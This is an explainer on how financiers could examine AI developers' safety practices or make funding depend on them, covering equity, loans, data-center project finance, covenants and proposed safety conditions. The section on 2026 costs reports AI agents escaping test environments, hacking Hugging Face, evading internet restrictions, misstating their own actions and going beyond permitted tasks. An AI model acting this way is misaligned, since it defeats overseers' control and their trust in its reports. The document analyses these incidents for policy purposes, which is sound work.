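# Lender and Investor Due Diligence on AI Safety Practices

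## How money reaches AI developers and what financiers check

Due diligence means the checks that a lender or investor makes before committing money and repeats while the money is outstanding. In most deals, these checks cover the borrower's accounts, customers, legal disputes and the value of any collateral. In artificial intelligence, they could extend to safety practices, meaning what a developer does to prevent serious harm from its models. The most relevant practices are those of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Whether financiers could make funding conditional on how safely these companies behave depends partly on contracts, because a shareholder in a developer, a bank that lends to it and a bondholder who finances a building it uses have very different claims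 on it.

The largest technology companies used to pay for most of their AI spending out of their own income. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI companies' investment outgrew their internal cash in 2025, and their use of outside finance accelerated in the first half of 2026. In December 2025, analysts expected the five "hyperscalers", which run very large data centers (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle), to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, analysts had raised their forecast for 2028 to more than $1 trillion.

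### Shares

Investors who buy listed shares usually pay the previous owner, not the company. The company raises money only when it sells new shares, as Google's parent, Alphabet, did in the second quarter of 2026 for just under $85 billion. Pension funds, asset managers and private savers supply this money. A share binds the company to its charter, company law and disclosure rules, and usually gives the holder a vote, but it contains no promise about how managers will run the business. Buyers mostly check published accounts, earnings forecasts and price. They have the most leverage when the company wants to sell new shares. Between share sales, they rely on stewardship, which means using dialogue, votes and published expectations to influence companies they own.

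Before a company lists on a stock exchange, it sells shares, or notes that convert into shares, to investors it selects. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. These investors contract directly with the developer and have the most influence before they sign, when they can bargain over price, access to information and sometimes a board seat. They normally examine revenue, costs, customers and legal claims.

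Investors' bargaining position can be weak. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, about 80% of all the money it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. A company with that much unspent money can turn down an investor whose conditions it dislikes, at least until its computing bills fall due. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Anthropic's investors, customers, cloud suppliers, distributors and competitors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A supplier that expects to recover its investment through cloud revenue has a reason to invest that an ordinary fund lacks.

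A first public share offering lets the general public buy shares in the company. The International Business Times article *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* describes the process in the United States. The company publishes a registration statement at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. This statement contains the prospectus, the legal document that describes the company and its risks to possible buyers. An amended filing gives the number of shares and a price range. Executives and bankers then pitch the offering to institutional investors, usually for one or two weeks, and set the final price the evening before trading begins. The banks that sell the shares, called underwriters, check the prospectus closely because American law lets investors sue them over false statements in it.

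Large investors have the most influence during those weeks of marketing, when they can stay away or bid low. Their votes may have little effect afterwards. In the offering that Anthropic filed for in October 2026, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company also chooses when to sell its shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited safety concerns in September 2026 when he said that OpenAI would not list that year, as Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*.

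### Corporate loans and bonds

A corporate loan or bond binds the company that borrows. Banks supply most of the loans, while insurers, pension funds and other institutions buy the bonds. To judge whether the borrower can repay, they check its cash flow, existing debts and credit rating, which is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to default. Lenders have the most influence before they sign, and they regain some of it when the borrower needs to refinance or wants a commitment waived.

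So far the hyperscalers have had little need to win over lenders or investors. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports that their bond issues passed $100 billion in 2025. The Bank of England judged that investors had absorbed the 2026 issues easily, but noted that the companies' falling free cash flow makes them more dependent on future refinancing. If that dependence keeps growing, lenders should gain bargaining power.

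Anthropic's borrowing shows what lenders ask of a younger company. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley gave it a five-year, $15 billion revolving credit facility, which it can draw, repay and draw again. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), the interest margin runs from 0.75 percentage points over a benchmark at an A rating to 1.25 points at BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The banks hold guarantees and security, which they release if two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade.

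Conditional capital is money that a financier offers, prices or continues only if the recipient meets stated conditions. It is common in AI finance on commercial terms. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chip company Broadcom at 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The reported conditions in these deals concern ratings, revenue and equipment deliveries, but they show that a lender can tie the price of financing to a borrower's conduct or results when both sides can measure them.

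Lenders do not always get the information they need. When bankers offered investors $4.6 billion of notes that depended on Anthropic's credit alone, some declined because they had not received a detailed look at its finances, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Lenders normally receive such information. A lender who cannot get a company's accounts is in a weak position to ask for its safety test results.

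### From the lender to the model

Project finance is lending that is repaid from one project's income, with little or no claim on the sponsor, the firm that promotes the project. A data center's sponsor is usually a property or infrastructure business, which sets up a separate company to own the building and borrow for it. Banks, bond investors and private credit funds (non-bank lenders) provide the debt, which Mondaq's *Financing The Data Center Boom* puts at 60% to 80% of the cost in many deals. Lenders often want the sponsor to guarantee that it will finish the building and pay for cost overruns. They study the tenant's credit and the clauses under which the tenant could end the lease. They also check the electricity supply, since a completed building without power may earn nothing. Moody's *Power without delivery* treats this as a growing source of risk.

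Lenders make a loan to a project company, which builds a data center and leases it to an AI company. The tenant trains or operates models there, and the project company repays the loan from the tenant's rent.

Financing for a $16 billion campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is another step removed from the AI developer. CNA's *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* reports that Related Digital is building the campus for Oracle as part of a joint expansion with OpenAI. Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds for the project in April 2026, and funds run by the asset manager PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them, according to Bloomberg. The bonds finance a building that Oracle leases, and OpenAI gets computing capacity through its own agreement with Oracle. This arrangement doesn't require a contract between the bondholders and OpenAI, so the bondholders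 may have no right to information from OpenAI, including about the safety practices for its models.

Other deals put fewer companies between the lender and the AI developer. Meta, which develops its own models, announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025 for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. A separate company, Beignet Investor, raised $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. The BIS says that in such ventures the technology company typically holds a minority stake, commits to long leases and may guarantee some payments. Lenders then depend directly on the credit of a company that builds models, even though the borrower is still a separate company.

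Guarantees can again turn a lender's attention away from the developer. Anthropic has pursued data center leases in its own name and discussed having Google guarantee the rent, according to CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. A lender with that guarantee would care mainly about Google's ability to pay. Chip financing can also include a guarantee. In October 2026, Blackstone and a group of banks agreed to provide $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Senior lenders have less reason to study Anthropic because, if it fails to pay, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for.

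Lenders sometimes decide who the tenant will be. The Hindustan Times reported in *Oracle's Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit* that lenders balked at financing an expansion of a complex in Abilene, Texas, with Oracle as tenant, and its builder, Crusoe, leased the space to Microsoft instead. Many institutions limit how much they may have at risk with one company, and Oracle's debts had pushed them to those limits. The case is good evidence that project lenders have real influence before they commit money. Because they used it over credit, we can infer little about whether they would use it over safety.

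### The terms of a loan

Suppose a project company borrows $1 billion to build a data center. Before the bank releases the money, the company must meet the loan's conditions precedent, such as showing a signed lease. While the loan is outstanding, covenants require the company to do certain things, such as keep the building insured, and to refrain from others. Covenants are also one of the ten Equator Principles, a voluntary framework that financial institutions use to assess the environmental and social risks of projects. An event of default is a breach or other event, such as a missed interest payment, that lets lenders demand repayment or enforce their security, for instance by taking over the building.

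Lenders closely watch the debt service cover ratio, which is the project's income available for debt payments divided by the payments due in the same period. A data center with $130 million available in a year and $100 million to pay has a ratio of 1.3. If a covenant sets the minimum at 1.2, a fall in available income to $115 million breaches it, even though the project can still make all its payments due that year. The breach gives lenders a warning and a reason to step in before they lose money.

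### What there is to check about safety

A developer's safety practices consist of testing models for dangerous abilities, safeguarding the ones it releases, securing its systems against theft and intrusion, reporting incidents, and keeping rules for when to delay or stop work. Anthropic described several of its own in its prospectus, which NDTV Profit summarized. The company makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It runs monitoring systems and automated classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous use), and it verifies customers to an extent that depends on how they access the model. It warned that people may circumvent these safeguards or accidentally disable them, and that they can become outdated.

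For any safety practice, a financier could ask whether the developer has a policy, whether it follows the policy, and whether the policy works. A published document can show whether a policy exists. Checking whether staff follow it requires internal records or an external evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices) with enough access. To learn whether the policy works, someone has to try to defeat the safeguards or study an attacker's attempt to do so, since a record without known failures may only mean that nobody capable has tried.

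Anthropic mixes these questions in its warnings. The company has failed to follow its policy if an employee switches off a classifier by mistake, but it has followed a policy that failed if an attacker gets around a classifier that is running as intended. In the prospectus, Anthropic also says that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that a few of the attempts succeeded. Its monitoring found the group but did not prevent every intrusion. An investor who had checked only that Anthropic had a monitoring policy would not have learned how well the monitoring detected or prevented attacks.

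Investors often ask about AI under the broad heading of "responsible AI", which includes privacy, copyright, bias, energy use and the effect on jobs. Prospectuses also mix these subjects. Anthropic listed catastrophic risk in the same filing as copyright disputes, AI taxes, government surveillance and economic disruption, the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Catastrophic-risk safety is narrower and concerns severe, large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or taking destructive actions nobody authorized.

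For a financier, catastrophic risks differ from a developer's other risks in how much they can cost and who bears the loss. A court can order a developer to compensate authors for copyright infringement, and an investor can estimate the award from earlier cases. A catastrophe has few useful precedents, and most of the loss would fall on people who never dealt with the company. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports Anthropic's warning that damages from such an incident could be too large to insure. Some problems involve both kinds of risk. Weak computer security, for example, can expose private data and also let someone steal a dangerous model. But a fund can ask a developer about privacy and electricity and truthfully report that it has examined responsible AI, without ever asking how the developer tests for dangerous abilities.

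There are three main positions on what financiers should do about AI developers' safety practices. The first is that they should price safety conduct as an ordinary investment risk, like lawsuits and cyberattacks, because a serious incident would cost investors money. The second is that they should make capital conditional on safety conduct, because prices leave out harm to outsiders and developers need money badly enough to accept terms. Opponents of both think financiers are the wrong people to police AI, since they lack the expertise, profit from faster growth and, unlike governments, answer to clients rather than the public. The disagreement is about how much of the harm financiers would bear as losses, whether their votes and contracts can influence the people who decide what to release, whether outsiders can tell safeguards that work from those that exist only on paper, and whether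 pressure changes developers' conduct or just sends them to less demanding financiers.

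## The view that safety conduct is an ordinary investment risk

Those who see safety conduct as an ordinary investment risk treat it like any other conduct that could lose investors money. A fund that buys shares in a drug company reads its trial results, and a bank that lends to an airline asks how it maintains its planes. Similarly, an AI developer that handles its models carelessly may have to pay damages or fines, withdraw a product it spent heavily to build, or lose customers. Even an investor who cares only about returns therefore has a reason to check a developer's safety practices before investing.

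Suppose an investor thinks a developer has a 5% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $20 billion. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. An otherwise identical rival with a 2.5% chance has half that expected cost and is worth more. Lenders have a further reason to care, because they earn the same interest however fast the developer grows but can lose the whole loan if it fails.

Under this view, financial institutions would have to do little that they don't already do. Pension trustees who must act in their members' financial interest can examine safety conduct without agreeing on ethics or on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Checking companies early can also help investors avoid losses. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, uses language models to check companies within 24 hours of buying their shares. According to the Irish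 broadcaster RTÉ, the fund says it identified and sold several risky holdings before the wider market reacted. This is the fund's own account, and those cases concerned problems such as forced labor, corruption and fraud, but a fund could check for careless AI development in the same way.

### What Norges Bank expects of companies

The Norwegian fund illustrates this view well because its managers justify their expectations by returns. In its annual report on responsible investment, Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) described its "one mission" as generating long-term financial returns. In 2023, its chief executive, Tangen, and its chief governance and compliance officer, Smith Ihenacho, set out its position on responsible AI under three headings.

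The first is board accountability. Directors should oversee how the company balances competitive deployment of AI against the risks, including those to people and wider society. They need expertise in proportion to those risks and should oversee AI policies that follow international standards such as the OECD's AI Principles. An investor could ask which directors understand the company's models and what they have reviewed.

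Under transparency and explainability, a company should be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its systems, and how they align with human values and intent. It should tell people when they are dealing with AI. It should also give trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators, enough information to verify a system and assess its risks.

The expectations on risk management are the closest to frontier safety concerns. Companies should evaluate their systems' limitations and the consequences of failure, and ensure "effective human oversight and control". Systems that could pose especially severe risks should have additional controls. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also want independent verification and regular audits.

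These expectations do not explicitly mention loss of control, in which a developer can no longer direct or stop its own system, although human oversight is plainly relevant to it. They also do not name any dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, or cover pausing. A developer could meet all of these expectations without ever deciding which test result would make it stop training a model or hold back a release.

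Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests*, an undated document that refers readers to the earlier view, has since added AI to the fund's formal expectations of companies. It repeats the call for additional controls on AI that could pose severe risks but, like the earlier view, contains no rule about when to stop. It also asks companies to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse of their products, including by third parties, which would cover a criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack.

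Formal expectations matter because the fund bases its quarterly screening of companies on them. But Norges Bank Investment Management chooses its screening measures based on the numerical data that outside providers can supply. For data and AI, *Consumer interests* suggests that companies report figures such as data breaches, content removal requests and privacy complaints. A developer could do well on all of these while its models were getting better at hacking, which the fund would have to learn about by talking to the company.

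If talks with a company fail, the fund can vote against directors, support shareholder proposals or sell its shares. As a minority investor, it cannot direct a company to act, and it considers selling because of risk only when the financial risk is significant. Norway's Council on Ethics can recommend excluding a company on ethical grounds alone, so the fund doesn't rely only on the financial argument.

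### What other investors expect

Other large investors have agreed on a common list through a coalition on ethical AI convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact. The coalition had 64 investor members managing $11.3 trillion in November 2025, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The asset managers Amundi (Europe's largest), Fidelity International, Candriam and Boston Common Asset Management help steer it.

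The members' reasoning is partly financial. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) warns that technology companies without robust AI controls face "reputational as well as revenue losses", and that society faces a tremendous risk. It asks companies to adopt and publish ethical principles for AI, show strong governance, explain how they apply the principles to particular products, and assess AI's impact, especially on human rights.

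The coalition asks for more than Norges Bank does on human rights assessments, but less on severe risks and independent verification. Its statement also doesn't mention loss of control, dangerous capabilities or pausing. Candriam brought its own initiative on facial recognition into the coalition, and some members now question companies that sell the technology.

Companies have met the easier requests. In the coalition's first phase (2022 to 2024), 19 of the 44 companies it approached published AI principles, and some told investors that the coalition had prompted or sped up the decision. Others may have published anyway, since AI principles were spreading across the industry. By late 2025, 52 of 76 companies had responded in some way, but the largest American cloud companies, which finance, supply or build many of the most capable models, were still avoiding dialogue. A later review by the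 Alliance found that 38% of major technology companies published AI principles and none published the results of a human rights impact assessment, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI’s Human Rights Blind Spot*.

The financial argument may explain why these lists leave out the most severe risks. An investor looking for risks to returns starts with harms that have already cost companies money. *Consumer interests* gives the examples of opioid settlements, which cost billions of dollars, and privacy penalties, which cost hundreds of millions. Until recently, no frontier developer had faced comparable costs for losing control of a model.

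### What unsafe conduct cost in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following months give investors some evidence of what such conduct can cost.

The safety failures also caused delays. In late September, training of OpenAI's most advanced models was on hold because an agent had got around internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had misstated its own actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Neither outlet gave a figure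 for lost revenue. OpenAI plans to train the same base model further for later versions, so it may recover much of what it spent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). When it confirmed the investigation, the FTC did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In mid-October, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about security incidents and safeguards (Engadget,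 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Most of their claims concern ChatGPT's effect on users, including allegations that it encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They are seeking penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, but have yet to prove their allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

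California's suit, filed on November 16, is about how OpenAI developed and tested the models themselves. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

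According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI had told the state of more than 80 occasions when its agents escaped its control in tests. A careful, large investor could have asked for the same count before investing.

The expected loss from the suit is hard to estimate. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the figure would be $2.5 billion. The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing how the company operates. An order that delayed new models could cost investors far more than the penalties, because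 much of what they are paying for is income from models that don't exist yet.

OpenAI's fundraising gives only a rough idea of how investors judged all this. In early November it closed the first $11 billion of a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) cites two investors who put the original target valuation at $1.5 trillion. The shortfall may not have been a penalty for safety conduct, since the Hindustan Times attributed the change in mood to worries about infrastructure spending and about new obstacles to data centers after the American midterm elections. The new valuation was 47% above March's $852 billion. Investors in the round could have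 known about the hack, the FTC probe and the eight states' suits, but not yet about California's.

Customers did not leave in visible numbers either. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, which began just before the hack. Revenue might have grown faster without the incident, but we can't tell from the reported figures.

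Share prices don't clearly show investors punishing careless conduct either. OpenAI isn't listed, so people who want to bet on it often trade shares in SoftBank, the Japanese group that is one of its largest investors. SoftBank fell by as much as 13% on September 14, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*. Technology shares were falling that day because leading developers had called for AI development to slow down, as Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) reported. If anything, this fall suggests that investors disliked the prospect of more caution. SoftBank had also dropped about 13% in June, on reports that OpenAI might delay its listing, according to National Herald's *SoftBank shares tumble on reports of possible delay to OpenAI IPO*. Around the time of the September fall, SoftBank reportedly borrowed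 $11.87 billion for its OpenAI investment, more than the $10 billion it had sought.

Unsafe conduct clearly delayed OpenAI and exposed it to legal claims, but the public figures don't show how much, if anything, investors lost because of it. They also suggest that financial self-interest may not make developers careful, because a pause costs money immediately, whereas the incident it prevents might never have happened. An investor who thinks only about the next few quarters could reasonably prefer a developer that doesn't pause.

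### Harm to outsiders and the diversified owner

Harm to outsiders affects a developer's value only if the victims stop doing business with it, persuade a government to act, or recover their losses in court. A victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. Even a victim who wins in court can collect only what the company has, and shareholders lose no more than they invested. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would escape at least $4 trillion of it. Norges Bank's managers seem to recognize part of the problem, since they support regulation that would give companies certainty about liability for AI.

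Supporters of the financial view also apply it to broadly diversified institutions, which James Hawley and Andrew Williams called "universal owners" in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). They argued that a large pension fund holds a cross-section of the economy, so its returns depend on how the whole economy performs. When one company in the portfolio pushes its costs onto others, the fund pays through its other holdings. The legal scholar Madison Condon applied this to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), arguing that diversified investors could rationally press oil companies to cut emissions even if that reduced the companies' profits.

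Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, including an AI developer. The developer could earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model without an expensive safeguard, but criminals would use the model to do $30 billion of damage to other listed companies. Someone who owned shares only in the developer would favor the release. The fund would gain $100 million from the developer and lose $300 million on everything else, so it should oppose the release on financial grounds alone. Norges Bank comes close to this reasoning in *Consumer interests*, where it says it benefits from value creation "across the economy".

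The result changes if most of the damage falls outside the fund's portfolio, for example if households, hospitals and governments bear $25 billion of it and listed companies bear only $5 billion. The fund then loses $50 million and still gains $100 million, so it profits from the release even though the harm to society is three times the developer's profit. In this example, the fund has a financial reason to object only if more than a third of the damage falls on companies it invests in.

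Roberto Tallarita made objections of this kind in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), a critique of the idea that index funds will restrain climate change out of self-interest. He argued that the funds' portfolios capture only part of the social damage, and that many polluters are private or state-owned companies that the funds can't influence. He also pointed to a legal conflict inside asset managers. A manager runs many funds with different holdings and owes duties to the investors in each, so it can't simply sacrifice a fund full of oil shares to benefit the others.

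All of these objections apply to AI. OpenAI is private, so an ordinary index fund has no vote there. A fund that concentrates on technology shares has different interests from one that owns the whole market. The whole-market fund also profits from fast AI development through the chip makers and cloud companies it holds, so AI would have to do more damage before the fund had a financial reason to oppose that development. The diversified-owner argument gives some investors a reason to care about harm to outsiders, mainly when it disrupts other listed businesses, as a cyberattack on banks would.

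### A loss that would destroy the market

In theory, the same argument is strongest for the worst catastrophes. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion in a stock market worth $100 trillion. Releasing a model early would make the developer 10% more valuable if all goes well, but would also raise from 1% to 2% the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out every share. The developer's expected value rises from $0.99 trillion to about $1.08 trillion, so its own shareholders gain. The rest of the market loses about $0.99 trillion in expected value, so someone who owned all of it should strongly oppose the early release.

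But market prices would be of little help to that owner. A trader who foresaw the catastrophe could not profit by betting on it, since no one would be left to pay. The added danger lowers the expected value of every share by about the same proportion, so it doesn't make the developer's shares cheaper relative to other companies' shares, and the developer's higher profits raise their price. The owner would also have to estimate the change from 1% to 2% without any past catastrophe as evidence.

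Fund managers have a further reason to disregard this risk. Norway's finance ministry measures the Norwegian fund's returns against a benchmark index that the ministry sets. A manager who sold the dangerous developer's shares would fall behind that index for as long as nothing went wrong. If the catastrophe came, the fund would lose everything along with the index, even if the manager had sold.

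## The view that capital should depend on safety conduct

Investors bear only part of the harm a careless developer could cause, so supporters of conditional capital want financiers to include safety commitments in their contracts. A developer that broke a commitment would pay more for its funding or stop receiving it. A lender might include these terms because it worries about being repaid, or because its clients or a government want it to.

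### Why asking may not be enough

Disclosure and dialogue depend on what the developer is willing to share. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions. One of these was how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its container, the closed environment meant to hold it. The letter gives only Casar's side of the exchange. A lender with a contractual right to that number could withhold money until the developer provided it.

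Developers can also rewrite promises that they make only to themselves. Many of their safety policies consist of if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key part of company frameworks. In the general form given by Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a company must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and will delay the model if they are not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its policy. That month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to the commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The timing doesn't show that investors wanted the pledge removed. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had already cut Anthropic's score twice, from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. An investor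 with the pledge in its contract could have refused to let Anthropic drop it.

Supporters argue that developers' need for money gives financiers leverage. Anthropic's leases for Broadcom equipment commit it to about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026). A company with bills that large may have to raise money repeatedly, and each time a financier can refuse to sign until it gets the safety commitments it wants.

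This argument is weaker when financiers compete to invest. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes venture investors competing for stakes in a small number of AI companies, at a time when private funds worldwide had $4.63 trillion still to invest. If one investor insists on a safety condition, the developer may find another who doesn't. Financiers would have more bargaining power if they agreed on common terms or if money became scarcer. There were some signs of scarcity in November 2026, when the Bank of England said, as Observer reported, that some private credit funds wanted to sell part of their AI and data center holdings because they had so much invested in the sector.

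Some investors have little bargaining power because they can't set conditions on a purchase they have already committed to make. In October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to delay its share offering until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. The funds had only about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, and Anthropic went ahead with the offering in November. A spokesperson said in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* that the funds would become shareholders automatically because they track an index that Anthropic was expected to join.

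### Who has proposed it

Few detailed proposals exist for making AI finance conditional on safety. The clearest, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), would place an independent supervisor inside each frontier developer. The supervisor would have an employee's access to the company and the power to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Developers would pay into a common fund, so that no developer directly paid its own supervisor. Investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would make this supervision "a condition of money, cover, and compute".

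The proposal has three stages. Developers would first publish who can stop a model's training or release, then give an outsider that power by contract, and eventually be subject to a law. The authors doubt that contracts alone would be enough, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. They also worry that the first developer to sign would fall behind its rivals, so they want the outsider's power to take effect only when a set number of developers have signed. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them a stake in the proposal.

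Others have proposed related schemes. AI Now Institute's *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public* calls on Congress to attach enforceable conditions to any federal investment in AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they would have a reason to demand higher interest from a developer they considered dangerous. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, more modestly suggests that investors write down their beliefs about AI and use them to decide what to ask of companies and which to avoid.

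Commercial lawyers at Goulston & Storrs come closer to actual loan terms in *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026). They suggest that lenders consider requiring companies that depend heavily on AI to maintain reasonable AI governance and risk controls. A borrower might also state that it knows of no misuse of its models, and report serious model failures. The lawyers are concerned with repayment and don't expect such terms to become standard soon. Their advice covers any business that relies on AI, so its wording would need to be much more specific to deal with a frontier developer's most dangerous models.

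Venture capital firms have mostly preferred voluntary commitments. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) reported that dozens of firms had signed a 2023 framework asking them to consider responsible AI in their due diligence, including testing products for safety. The law firm Day Pitney (2024) expected investors to ask more often for new standard warranties on generative AI. It advised companies to prepare by adopting a policy on AI tools and monitoring how staff use them, but these steps have little to do with whether a developer's own model is dangerous.

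### Whether any deal contains a safety condition

No publicly known AI financing appears to have a safety condition. Observer describes the terms of the $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic in some detail, including five-year leases signed by two Anthropic subsidiaries and a rent guarantee from the parent company, but mentions no promise about safety. Blackstone's funds provided $9 billion of the junior debt, at a yield above 10%, without the protection against losses that Broadcom gave the senior lenders. The funds would therefore have had more reason than the senior lenders to ask for a safety promise.

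Financiers have tried to influence companies' conduct for reasons other than safety. Nvidia chips secured a loan to SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, and the lenders tried to stop the company from launching them into orbit, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Lenders Reportedly Do Not Want Musk’s $40B AI Chips To Be*. The lenders feared that they could not recover the chips if SpaceX defaulted. It was unclear whether the restriction was in the final agreement. In 2025, SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on a change in the company's corporate structure. Both cases suggest that large financiers can set conditions that go beyond financial results when those conditions matter enough to them.

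Most credit agreements are private, so some may contain safety terms that nobody has reported. A condition that could cut off billions of dollars would be more likely to reach the press or a prospectus than a minor duty to report incidents, so the lack of any public mention is somewhat stronger evidence that no such condition exists.

### What a safety condition contains

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction unless its safeguards reliably block such requests. The promise is of little use to a lender unless the contract also specifies what evidence will show that the safeguards work, such as a month of attempts by outside experts to defeat them, and who will certify the result. The contract also needs a trigger, such as releasing the model without a certificate, and a remedy, such as a higher interest rate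 or a stop on further loan payouts.

The contract should also give the developer time to cure a breach before the remedy applies. Thirty days may be plenty of time to deliver a late report. A stolen model can't be recovered, so after a theft the lenders might instead require the developer to secure its remaining models by a deadline.

Lenders already have a model for much of this in sustainability-linked loans, whose terms depend on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets. LMA's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) has five components: choosing performance indicators, setting targets, linking the targets to the loan's terms, reporting results and verifying them. The industry has also drafted standard wording for these loans. Slaughter and May's *ACT Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* comments on that wording clause by clause, including the clause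 that adjusts the interest rate.

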